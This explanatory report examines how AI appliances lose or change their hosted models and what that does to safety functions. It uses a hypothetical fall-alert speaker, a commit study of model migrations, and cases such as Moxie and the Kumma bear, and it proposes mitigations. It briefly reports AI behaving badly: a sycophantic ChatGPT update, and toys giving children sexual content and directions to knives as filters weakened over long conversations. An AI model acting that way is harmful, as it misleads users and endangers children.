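Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 did reach customers of its API. The first worsened the answers to a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5, and to more of them from August 29 until Anthropic fixed it on September 4. A second fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The company later found that this fault had also affected Claude Opus 3, and it eventually identified three separate faults.

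These were accidental faults in the infrastructure around the models. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers, and another occasionally put characters from the wrong script into answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that users at first took the problems for normal variation, and that engineers said it was difficult to run one service on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic said that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand, and that detailed user reports helped it find the faults.

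At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, so an engineer who sent a single test clip would probably have missed them. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the faults were not in the weights.

### Fixed weights and harmless changes

Microsoft says that for generally available models, "Weights and APIs are fixed", and that security patches to the software that runs them don't affect the output. Only preview models may change. A device maker that avoids previews should therefore be safe from retraining under the same name, if Microsoft keeps its word.

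The monitoring data only partly fit this promise. One of the two suspected changes on Azure was in GPT-4o, while a dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's service showed no change between June and December 2025. The weights on Azure may well have stayed the same, since the test can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software. But fixed weights evidently don't guarantee fixed output, and the output determines whether the speaker calls for help.

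A stronger objection is that most of the detected changes may not matter, because the tests are sensitive enough to pick up differences no user would notice. One of the 37 suspected changes, at another hosting company called Chutes, probably only affected how the software labels tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the changes made a model less accurate or less safe, so we don't know how many of the 37, if any, would have led a speaker to miss more falls. The Anthropic faults are better evidence of harm because customers noticed them without any special test.

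### Repairs that reach every home

A provider can also repair a hosted model for all its customers at once. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update on a Friday. The company softened the update's effects late on Sunday by changing the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users did not have to install anything for either fix.

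Unsupported firmware never gets such a repair, and even a supported update, such as Honda's, can miss owners who don't install it. If a provider improves the model behind the fall-alert speaker, the improvement reaches old and new speakers on the same day, even if their owners never read email.

The device record therefore overstates the risk that a known fault will stay in people's homes for years, at least while the provider still runs the model. But it understates the risk that a working safety function will get worse during full support, without notice or an installed update. A provider's change may also reach all 10,000 speakers on the same afternoon, whereas a maker can send a firmware update to 100 homes first and stop if something goes wrong.

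How quickly a fault gets fixed depends on whether someone notices it. Millions of people talk to ChatGPT, and programmers complain loudly when Claude writes bad code. A fault that affected only a smart speaker's ability to recognise falls would produce few complaints, because the speaker would stay silent and the person who had fallen might be unable to report it.

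## What developers and device makers did when a model was withdrawn

The fourth premise is that makers do not reliably manage the change in time. Some do, such as Verint, which was comparing successors to Claude 3 Haiku before that model retired. To see how typical this is, Kim examined what thousands of software developers did when a provider withdrew a model they used. There is much less evidence about AI devices, and most of it comes from three products: a wearable assistant, a children's robot and a teddy bear.

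### How often developers were late

Many developers keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores every saved change, called a commit, with a short message explaining it. Kim searched for messages that named a retired model and contained words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

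Because keyword searches pick up a lot of irrelevant material, two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits. They agreed that only 62% moved a project away from a retired model. Many of the others moved a project onto that model or updated a list of model names. Kim used these judgements to correct the overall figures.

With the correction, an estimated 82% of migrations (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%) came after the model had shut down. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

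Of the late changes, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. In the earlier example of 10,000 speakers, even a one-week outage would mean around 190 missed falls.

Kim found little that predicted which developers would be on time. Popular projects made their changes no earlier than obscure ones. Projects that already used software for switching between providers made 70% of their changes late, compared with 72% for projects without it.

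Experience didn't help much either. Kim found 85 projects that had been through more than one retirement, and they were late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones. They did fix the later problems faster, after a median of 22 days instead of 45. With so few projects, Kim could rule out only a large improvement in how often they were late. A speaker that faces nine forced changes in ten years needs a maker that acts before each deadline, and makers may not learn to do that through practice alone.

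### Whether longer notice helps

Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before withdrawing its models, and developers were late in 89% of migrations from them. They were late in 66% of migrations from OpenAI's models and 64% from Google's. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, and developers were late in 13% of migrations from it.

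This suggests that most developers would cope if they had a year to prepare. But the figures for individual retirements are less tidy:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Share of changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 97% |
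| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 13–14% |

Across 13 retirements, users who had more notice tended to be late less often, with a correlation of −0.53. If notice made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). However, users of GPT-4 Vision Preview had three times as much notice as users of Claude 3 Haiku and were late more often.

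Kim also analysed the individual commits and found a clearer effect. If *p* is the share of late migrations, the odds of being late are *p* / (1 − *p*), and in Kim's corrected estimate they change with notice as follows:

new odds = old odds × (new notice / old notice)^(−1.36)

Doubling the notice therefore cuts the odds of being late by about 60%. If 89% of developers are late with 60 days' notice, the formula gives about 64% with six months and 41% with a year. The figure for the Assistants API is much lower than 41%, so notice was probably not the only factor. Kim suggests that developers planned ahead because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, whereas leaving a model usually means changing a name. The formula is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on only a dozen or so retirements, and everyone affected by the same retirement had the same notice.

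A shutdown deadline may not prompt developers to act if it is postponed. In early March 2026, Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1. From February to July, developers moved off the model at a fairly steady rate of 23 to 29 commits a week, with no rush before either date. By contrast, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, and did the same after two other Anthropic shutdowns.

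That surge suggests that many developers learned of the retirement only when their software stopped working. Some wrote in their commit messages that they found out from a 404 error. Providers email their warnings to the account that created the API key, which Kim points out may belong to a contractor. A device maker could miss a warning in the same way if it had hired an outside firm to build its server.

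### Failures that looked like answers

Apps often catch errors to avoid crashing, but this can also hide the error that a retired model returns. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the app's error handling had hidden the retirement. Some apps showed an apologetic chat message, while others returned an empty result or switched to a demonstration mode. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another project, an AI analysis feature had been failing silently for weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down.

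The fall-alert speaker could easily have the same fault. Its maker wouldn't want it to call for help whenever a request failed, so a programmer might treat a missing answer as "no fall". After the model was withdrawn, the server would record thousands of household sounds and no falls, which would look like good news unless someone compared it with the number of falls to expect.

The true share of silent failures is probably higher than 8%, because a developer has to discover a failure before writing a commit about it.

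Developers also seldom mentioned testing the replacement. Only 4.5% of the commit messages referred to an evaluation suite, a stored set of tests that shows whether the new model handles the old cases, and 11% of the changes added testing code. Developers may run tests without mentioning them. But only 8% of the messages mentioned changing the instructions given to the model, and most changes only replaced the old model's name with the new one. A speaker maker that only replaced the name would restore service without learning which falls the new model misses.

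### How far these results reach

The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to software in use. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a failure, and 14% were tidying up. Some late changes may not have been repairs because the project wasn't in use or the model kept answering for a while after its official shutdown. Since 82% of all migrations were late, the 40% figure suggests that roughly a third of all migrations were emergency repairs. Failures were more common with Anthropic's models, where developers described something broken in 63% of late migrations.

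The sample also leaves out abandoned apps, because their developers never wrote a commit about moving to a new model. It may miss some well-organised teams too, since they can keep the model's name in a settings panel outside the code and change it there without leaving a commit for Kim to find. Kim reports that 94% of migrations required editing the program itself because the name was written into it. That figure probably overstates how common it is to write the name into the code, since the search was most likely to find projects that did so.

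Above all, most of these projects are not consumer products. A hobbyist can leave an app broken for a month without hurting anyone. A company that sells fall alarms has paying customers, engineers on call and a good reason to fear a lawsuit, so it would be surprising if such companies missed 82% of their deadlines. But they get the same emails from providers and the same 60 days to act, and they have far more testing to do than a developer who only changes a model name.

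### One server or thousands of devices

The fall-alert speaker's requests go through its maker's server, so the maker can move all 10,000 units to a new model at once, including one that has been in a spare room for two years. The code change may be small. In the simplest kind of application Kim studied, the median migration added six lines of code.

If the speakers called the provider directly, each would store the model's name in its own software. The maker would have to update every speaker, and any that missed the update would keep requesting a model that no longer exists. An update that reached 95% of them would leave 500 homes without fall detection. Honda had this problem when it asked drivers to update their cars before the 3G networks closed.

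The disadvantage of a server is that if the maker closes it, every device loses the model at once, even if the provider still sells that model.

### Three ways to lose a model

An AI device can therefore lose access to its model even if the provider hasn't retired it. The device maker may go out of business or drop the product, or the provider may cut off that maker's access.

| Cause | Is the model still available? | Warning in known cases | Who can restore the function |
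|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | No | From none to a year | The device maker, with another model |
| The device maker closes or drops the product | Yes | Ten days to about seven weeks | Owners or volunteers, if the maker releases the software they need |
| The provider cuts off the device maker | Yes, for other customers | Apparently none | The provider, or the maker with another provider |

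A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A year's notice of a model's retirement would not help the owner of a device whose maker has closed. A maker that loses its account needs a model from a different company, and few developers have practice at switching providers. Of the migrations Kim studied that named a new model, only 8% moved to another provider.

The best-known AI devices that lost their models did so because the maker closed or the model provider cut the maker off. Model retirements may still have affected other products, but journalists would have had nothing to report if a maker moved its devices to a new model smoothly, or if nobody noticed that the move went badly.

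### The Humane AI Pin

The AI Pin was a small wearable computer with a camera, which its maker, Humane, promoted as a replacement for the smartphone. It first shipped in April 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The cheapest version cost $700, plus $24 a month for the service (Gruber, 2025).

On February 18, 2025, Humane announced that it was selling most of the company to HP for $116 million. Every AI Pin would stop working properly at noon Pacific time on February 28, when the devices would lose their connection to Humane's servers and the company would delete its customers' data. PetaPixel's *Humane’s AI Pin is Dead and All Devices Will Stop Working* (2025) reported that offline features would still work, and Humane gave checking the battery level as an example.

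Even the earliest buyers had the Pin for only about ten months. Every Anthropic model retired since October 2025 was available for longer than that. The second premise compares the life of a model with the life of the hardware, but a young company may give up on its product before the model is retired or the hardware wears out.

HP bought most of Humane, and Humane wound down the Pin as part of the deal. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* identified the closest precedent as a $300 smart-home hub whose servers Nest Labs shut off in 2016. In this respect, AI made little difference, and the history of earlier connected devices was a good guide to what happened.

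### Moxie, KidFilter and OpenMoxie

Moxie was a talking robot for children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, said it could help children with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or anxiety, but did not sell it as a medical product, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* (2023) listed a sale price of $800.

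Mozilla's review describes how the robot held a conversation in late 2023:

1. Moxie sent the child's voice to Google, whose software turned it into text.
2. Embodied's own language software tried to produce a reply.
3. If it couldn't, some of the text went to OpenAI, whose model wrote one.
4. Embodied filtered OpenAI's reply before Moxie said it aloud.

Embodied told parents that its filter, KidFilter, let children chat with Moxie while "filtering out any inappropriate topics or responses". HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* quotes a description of KidFilter as "cloud-based software" that checks each conversation for prohibited topics. The safety check therefore ran outside the home, on computers that Embodied paid for.

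In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. According to its *Closing FAQs*, a lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Moxie would probably stop working "within days", and the app parents used to manage it would end too. Embodied offered no refunds, but said that if anyone bought the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice.

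All of Moxie's abilities needed a constant connection to a cloud AI system, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). The models were still on sale to other customers, but Moxie's owners were about to lose the company that paid for the models and ran the software around them.

*I don’t Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies design robots like Moxie to form strong bonds with children, so a sudden shutdown can cause distress. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) studied the company's announcements and owners' reactions online, and concluded that parents were left to deal with the emotional and technical problems themselves.

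#### What OpenMoxie restored

Embodied's FAQ had said that nobody could reproduce Moxie's cloud services locally. Within two months, the company released OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a computer in the family's home and partly replaces Embodied's servers.

Moxie needed a software update before it could connect to OpenMoxie. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install version 24.10.803 before the servers closed, which would happen by January 30, 2025. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* warns that owners who missed the update could not use OpenMoxie. Owners of Belkin's plugs had faced the same kind of deadline.

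DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, lists what a family needs: a computer on the home network, a free program called Docker and a paid OpenAI account. Daily missions, reading and a workout game still worked, but some newer activities, such as the story maker, did not.

| | With Embodied's servers | With OpenMoxie |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Google | OpenAI's Whisper |
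| Open conversation | Embodied's software, then OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Separate check on replies | KidFilter | None listed |
| Parents' controls | Phone app | Web page on the home computer |
| Who maintains it | Embodied | The family, with help from volunteers |

OpenMoxie does not appear to include KidFilter, which ran in the cloud that Embodied closed. OpenMoxie's listed components include speech recognition and a "simple" chat service but no filter. OpenAI's models refuse some unsuitable requests, and the chat service may instruct the model to speak as if to a child, but neither is a separate check on what the model has written. Embodied made no promises about safety or regulatory compliance in its release letter.

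OpenMoxie restored the robot's conversation, apparently without the filter, so the robot could again say something unsuitable to a child. Parents also gained some control, since they could now remove activities and write simple conversations. Many parents whose child loved the robot would reasonably have accepted the risk, but they needed to know about it.

OpenMoxie still depends on hosted models for speech recognition and conversation. OpenAI will shut down whisper-1, its hosted version of Whisper, in February 2027. If a family's copy of OpenMoxie still uses that model then, the robot will stop understanding speech, and Embodied can no longer fix this for everyone from one server. Each family would have to update its own copy, provided a volunteer has written an update.

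### Kumma and the model that changed

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, is the clearest case of an AI toy whose model and safety behaviour seem to have changed after sale. Its default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In November 2025, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) reported that AI toys could have disturbing conversations. Their report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, was *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, and it covered four AI toys. One of them, Kumma, gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in conversations lasting more than ten minutes, sometimes discussed sexual topics in depth, according to Combs (2025).

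OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Ars Technica, December 2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. OpenAI told The New York Times, in *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025), that FoloToy had broken its policies and that OpenAI monitors and enforces its rules for every developer. But the timing suggests that PIRG's tests, rather than OpenAI's own monitoring, prompted the suspension.

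It isn't clear what happened to the bears that children already had. They may have been able to use another model, since GPT-4o was only the default.

The suspension was short. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* reported that FoloToy's web portal was again offering OpenAI models before the end of November, now GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* also reported that OpenAI had "seemingly" restored the company's access.

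FoloToy also carried out an internal safety audit and changed the toy. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. This is evidence against assuming that a change of model makes a device less safe, but it is hard to say how much the new model contributed, because FoloToy strengthened its own safeguards at about the same time.

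PIRG tested the bear again for its 2026 report and found the earlier problems still fixed, but it had become less clear which AI model the bear used, according to Pendley (2026) in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*. Shoppers have little chance of identifying the model if a consumer group that tests toys can't easily do so. Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, points out that a bear bought in November could be a substantially different product by February without the family realising.

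A provider's power to cut off a customer can protect people. When Kumma was giving children dangerous answers, OpenAI could act against every bear at once. But if OpenAI suspended the maker of the fall-alert speaker, rightly or wrongly, for breaking a rule, the speakers would stop recognising falls, which would endanger users who had done nothing wrong.

### AI toys in late 2026

PIRG's latest tests also suggest that a toy maker should try a replacement model in long conversations, because a few short questions could miss unsafe answers. The group tested seven AI toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and said where to find dangerous objects around the house. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that the toys'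 filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

By December 2, Amazon was removing most toys with AI chatbots from its website, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. This will keep new toys out of homes but won't remove the ones already there. Those could face a greater risk of a shutdown like Moxie's, because their makers must keep paying for hosted models while losing the sales that fund them.

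The next retirement could also affect some of these toys. In March 2026, PIRG identified more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's technology (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, Kumma's original default model, on January 14, 2027. Any toy that still uses it will need a different model by then, less than three weeks after Christmas.

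## Ways to keep a safety function when the model goes

The Nest Protect can do its main job without its servers. The maker of the fall-alert speaker can copy part of that design and protect the rest of the safety function in other ways, but it must prepare most of these before it receives a retirement notice.

### A minimum that works without the model

*Closing the Blinds* (2017), a study of smart-home privacy, uses the term "minimum reliable product" for the basic functions a device has without cloud support. A smart thermostat that loses its server, for example, should still work as an ordinary thermostat. When the researchers cut seven devices off from the internet, four kept some functions and three became useless. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (2024) found that 21 of 41 home devices had no local connection to fall back on, although guidelines from ENISA, the European Union's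 cybersecurity agency, say that a device should keep working if its cloud service fails.

For the speaker, the minimum might be a help button and a chip that recognises a cry for help. The chip matters because cloud voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa can't recognise speech during an outage, according to *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025). The speaker could also respond to a loud thud by asking "Are you okay?" and calling for help if nobody answers. However, Senecta's gate let through about 125 clips a day, and few people would keep a speaker that questioned them that often. The fallback needs a much stricter trigger, so it would miss quiet falls.

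A local fallback can help when the provider retires the model or cuts off the maker, or when the maker closes. After the maker closes, the fallback can summon help only if the call bypasses the maker's server. The speaker then needs its own phone connection, which adds to its price and could fail as Toyota's 3G units did.

The fallback also has to take over at the right moment. Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, reviews systems that run a home from a computer inside it. In one of them, HearthNet, software can operate a device only while it holds a time-limited permission called a lease. The speaker could similarly rely on an hourly confirmation from the maker's server that the model had just answered a few test clips correctly. If three hours passed without one, the speaker would turn on its fallback and a warning light. This would work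 even if the maker had gone bankrupt and had no staff left to warn anyone.

### Fixed checks on what the model can trigger

A fixed check is ordinary code that examines the model's proposed action before the appliance carries it out. In a medicine dispenser, for example, a check could prevent the release of more tablets than the prescription allows, and it would work equally well after a change of model.

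*HASTE* (2026) gives a simplified example for AI agents. Code rejects any action that a rule expressly forbids, such as turning off a protection, and lets routine actions through. A second language model judges the ambiguous ones and answers only SAFE or UNSAFE. The rules still work after a model is retired, but a provider can retire the second model too, so a maker should put as many of the safety checks as it can into the rules.

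Actions that are safe on their own can still conflict. For example, the speaker might unlock the front door for an ambulance crew, and a bedtime routine might lock it again a moment later. *Knox* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such conflicts. It first confirms that at least one combination of device states satisfies every safety rule, since otherwise no routine could be safe. It then checks the rules at each point between two commands, both for a single routine and for several running at once. Two routines of five commands each can interleave in 252 ways, too many for most people to check by hand.

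Fixed checks can block useful actions, but they don't always make a system less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that such checks raised the share of tasks AI agents completed, because the blocked actions would have corrupted data the agents needed.

Fixed checks can stop the speaker from calling an ambulance over a dropped pan, but they can't solve the bigger problem of detecting a fall that the model missed. A rule that compensates for one model's tendencies, such as Senecta's rule about furniture, also needs testing again with the next model.

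### Making a retirement visible

Kim advises developers to make their programs "fail loudly" when a model doesn't respond. The speaker's server should distinguish between kinds of failure. After a timeout, it can retry and, if that fails, use the fallback. After a 404 or 410 error, retrying won't help, so the server should alert an engineer, switch every speaker to its fallback and tell the owners. It should never record a failed request as "no fall".

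The maker can also check for upcoming retirements. The data OpenAI's API returns about each model includes an optional shutdown date, which a server can check daily. Anthropic lets customers download their usage by model and API key, which could reveal a forgotten old server. Kim suggests a program that compares the model names in a company's code with the providers' retirement lists and blocks new software releases until someone fixes any matches. Kim also thinks providers should put retirement warnings in API responses, where a running program could detect them, as well as in emails.

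These measures are cheap, so a maker has little excuse for leaving them out. But they don't restore fall detection, and automatically replacing the model produces no error that would trigger them. The hourly test clips might reveal a replacement that was much worse, but not one that missed a few more falls.

Owners also need to know what has stopped working and what to do instead. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* advises manufacturers ending support to tell owners exactly which features they will lose. A message could read "This speaker can no longer detect falls. Press the button to call for help" instead of "Some services are unavailable."

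### Testing the successor before the switch

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a "frozen regression suite", a small, fixed set of tests covering important cases and past failures. The company reruns it whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change, to check that the outputs still meet the requirements even if the wording differs.

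The maker should also test by groups of related cases, such as falls on carpet or slides off the bed. *CASPER* (2026) proposes an automated way to do this. In a small manual trial with several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code for databases and logins stayed reliable from version to version, but tasks requiring a strict data format often went wrong.

At Verint, where a forced change of model comes about once a year, Casey and colleagues follow six steps:

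1. List the models that meet the company's legal, privacy and cost requirements.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the required format.
3. Compare the rest with the old model on correct answers and on how often they say they don't know.
4. Drop any that are clearly slower, less correct or more likely to give no answer.
5. Check the style of the answers, adjust the instruction if necessary and test again.
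6. Choose one or more models that cover every region and type of input.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave better answers than the old model but failed the fourth step because it was slower. Its median response time on one test set was 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.19 seconds for the old model. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of its work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files.

On Verint's own questions, the best automatic marking program marked an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers as correct, so the team had people mark a sample and used their marks to correct the comparisons between models.

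Nagvekar's *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (2026) recommends that every AI application have a named person responsible for its model and a tested fallback model always ready. It recommends manual upgrades for high-risk uses. Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* adds that companies should tie each tested model to its own instructions and settings, so that no customer receives an untested combination.

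Both guides suggest trying a new model on a small share of live requests first. For the speaker, a week's trial could reveal slow replies or many false alarms, but not a modest rise in missed falls. If 5% of the 10,000 speakers switched, their owners would have only about ten serious falls that week, at the earlier assumption of one per owner per year.

Mirroring, which Microsoft also mentions, is better. The server sends each clip to both models but acts only on the old model's output, and engineers review the clips on which the models disagree. Mirroring a tenth of the speakers for 30 days would cover about 80 falls and cost around $34,000 at the list price Junca and Junca gave. It would not reveal falls that both models missed, and owners would have to agree to let people review their recordings.

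### Paying to keep the old model

OpenAI says that "in some cases" customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team for details. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes a related service in which large customers reserve a set amount of a model's capacity per minute. This guarantees access at busy times but does not guarantee that retired models stay available. At Senecta's costs, 10,000 speakers would use almost $8 of model time a minute, or about $4 million a year, before any premium for keeping an old model available.

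Another company may also sell the same model for longer. According to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon Web Services will keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its Bedrock service until April 8, 2027, more than four months after Anthropic retired it on its own API, though the price may rise from January 8. Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a developer's guide written with the help of a language model, gives the extended-access price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

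A maker can't rely on signing up for Bedrock after the notice arrives, because once a model is due for retirement there, AWS accepts no new customers for it and sells no new reserved capacity. Existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days, so a maker that keeps Bedrock as a backup should send it regular test requests. The extra time may also shrink. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the notice period can be as short as 45 days for models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms.

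Anthropic also promised, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but stored weights alone don't keep an appliance working. A speaker, for example, needs a model running on computers that answer its requests, and Anthropic says the cost of running models for the public grows roughly in line with their number. After the model is retired, the speaker's requests still fail, and its maker can't take the weights to another company.

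A preserved model can be brought back. Claude Opus 3 retired on January 5, 2026, but customers can still request access through the API. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company intends to grant these requests liberally but isn't committing to do the same for every model. It chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of it. A model that runs a fall detector seems unlikely to get the same treatment, even if it is dependable, because nobody talks to it.

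### Running an open-weight model

If the maker runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no model provider can withdraw it. The maker controls when the model changes but has to maintain everything around it. The hardware will also need replacing eventually. Microsoft has announced the end of life of one series of machines it rents out for AI, and customers who run models on them will have to move to other hardware.

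Paying a host per request to run an open-weight model gives less protection. AWS removed several of Meta's Llama models from Bedrock on July 7, 2026, and plans to remove versions of Gemma and Qwen on March 30, 2027. The appliance maker could still download the same weights and run them elsewhere, but it would need to repeat its tests on the new system.

Self-hosting also becomes more expensive per speaker as a product ages. Suppose a maker serves 10,000 speakers with two rented machines at $5 an hour each, and always needs two in case one breaks down. The machines cost $87,600 a year, or about $9 per speaker. When only 500 speakers remain, they cost about $175 per speaker. The maker would have a strong reason to shut down the service, even though the remaining owners might depend on it most.

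Running the model inside the speaker, as the DESAMO device described earlier does, avoids the server bill but requires a more powerful chip. Zhou describes tests of small models that controlled a home through the Home Assistant automation platform. Versions with 16-bit and 8-bit weights stayed accurate, but a 4-bit version was noticeably worse at identifying which device and action a command referred to. On noisy or unfamiliar commands, accuracy was roughly 80% to 86%, and replies took five to six seconds. That delay would be acceptable after a fall. The accuracy figures are for home control, so they can't be used to estimate how many falls a small model would miss, but they are a reason to test one carefully.

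### If the maker fails

In software escrow, a company deposits its code with an independent third party, which releases it if the company fails. For the speaker, the deposit would need to include the server's code, the instruction, the answer form, the final rule and the tests. It would also need the cryptographic key that approves firmware updates, or the speakers might reject any new software. A maker that uses a hosted model can't deposit the model's weights because it doesn't have them.

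Even with escrow, someone still has to operate a server, pay for a model and take responsibility for mistakes. The maker could also sell every speaker with a setting for changing the server, so owners wouldn't need a last-minute update like OpenMoxie's.

Consumer Reports gives related advice on ending support, though it doesn't discuss escrow. Manufacturers should issue a final update that fixes known security holes and could disable connections the device no longer needs. They could also add a local API, which lets a phone or home hub control the device without the cloud, as Bose did for its SoundTouch speakers. If volunteers take over the software, the manufacturer should publish a list of the software's components so the volunteers can watch for new vulnerabilities. For an AI appliance, this list should also include the exact model and settings, since volunteers can't reproduce the tested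 behaviour without them.

### One retirement, from notice to switch

Two real retirements show how much notice a maker gets. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. Suppose the speaker's model had the same dates, and the maker already had a set of test recordings.

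| Step | 60-day notice | Six-month notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives, and engineers save the old model's answers to the tests | November 23 | October 1 |
| Candidates pass the checks on format and speed | November 30 | October 15 |
| Engineers finish the main tests and adjust the instruction | December 14 | November 12 |
| The chosen model passes a test on unused recordings | December 21 | December 10 |
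| Mirroring on a tenth of speakers ends | January 4 (about 38 falls) | February 8 (about 164 falls) |
| 5% of speakers switch | January 5 | February 9 |
| All speakers switch | January 12 | March 2 |
| Old model retires | January 22 | April 1 |

The 60-day plan is possible but has little slack. It runs through Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, and leaves the maker only ten days to return to the old model if something goes wrong. It also gives engineers only one week to test on unused recordings, so the maker must have set these aside before the notice. With six months, the maker could record new falls after the notice and would have 30 days to switch back.

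If no candidate passes in time, the maker's best protection is an already tested model from another provider. Without one, the maker has to choose between a successor with known weaknesses and the local fallback, and should tell owners before the change.

| Remedy | Can the maker add it in 60 days? | In six months? | Does it help if the maker closes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for retirement errors | Yes | Yes | No |
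| Tests of a successor | Yes, if the recordings exist | Yes | No |
| Local fallback using existing parts | Only a simple one | Probably | Yes, if the call has its own route |
| Access through a second company | Reliably only if the maker is already a customer | Same | No |
| Dedicated capacity | If the provider agrees | If the provider agrees | No |
| Open-weight model on the maker's servers | Unlikely without earlier tests | Possibly | Only if someone takes over the servers |
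| Model inside the speaker | Unlikely, even with a suitable chip | Possibly, with a suitable chip | Yes, for detection |
| Escrow | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if someone runs the software |

Neither notice period is long enough to add a new chip or button to speakers that people already own, so the maker has to decide on these parts before it sells the first speaker.

### What to freeze and what to update

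Moving the model into the speaker prevents the provider from withdrawing it, but also from repairing it. If engineers discovered after three years that the model misses falls whenever the television is on, a speaker past its end of support would keep that fault permanently.

If an attacker found a sound that made the model ignore a fall, that sound would work on every unsupported speaker for as long as it stayed in use. Consumer Reports calls unsupported devices that stay online "zombies", because hackers can exploit holes that nobody will repair. It cites reports that old Nest thermostats were still sending data to servers after their owners had lost remote control. Zhou warns that running software at home isn't inherently safer, since it can still be misconfigured or have its permissions misused.

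This is a good argument against freezing a model forever, but a weaker one against freezing it between tested updates, because a maker that controls the model can repair it and still choose when to change it. The risk also depends on what the model can do. A fall detector that processes sound from one room and outputs only "fall" or "no fall" gives an attacker much less to exploit than a toy that can search the web and talk to a child about anything.

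| Function | Better treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help button and siren | Freeze | The right behaviour doesn't change, and the code is short enough to test thoroughly |
| Limits on doses and other dangerous actions | Freeze, and change only after review | The limits shouldn't depend on which model is in use |
| Recognition of falls | Freeze between tested versions | A new model may repair old faults but add new failures |
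| Filter on a toy's conversation | Update often | People keep finding new ways around filters |
| Encryption and network software | Update for as long as the device is online | Attackers keep finding new holes |

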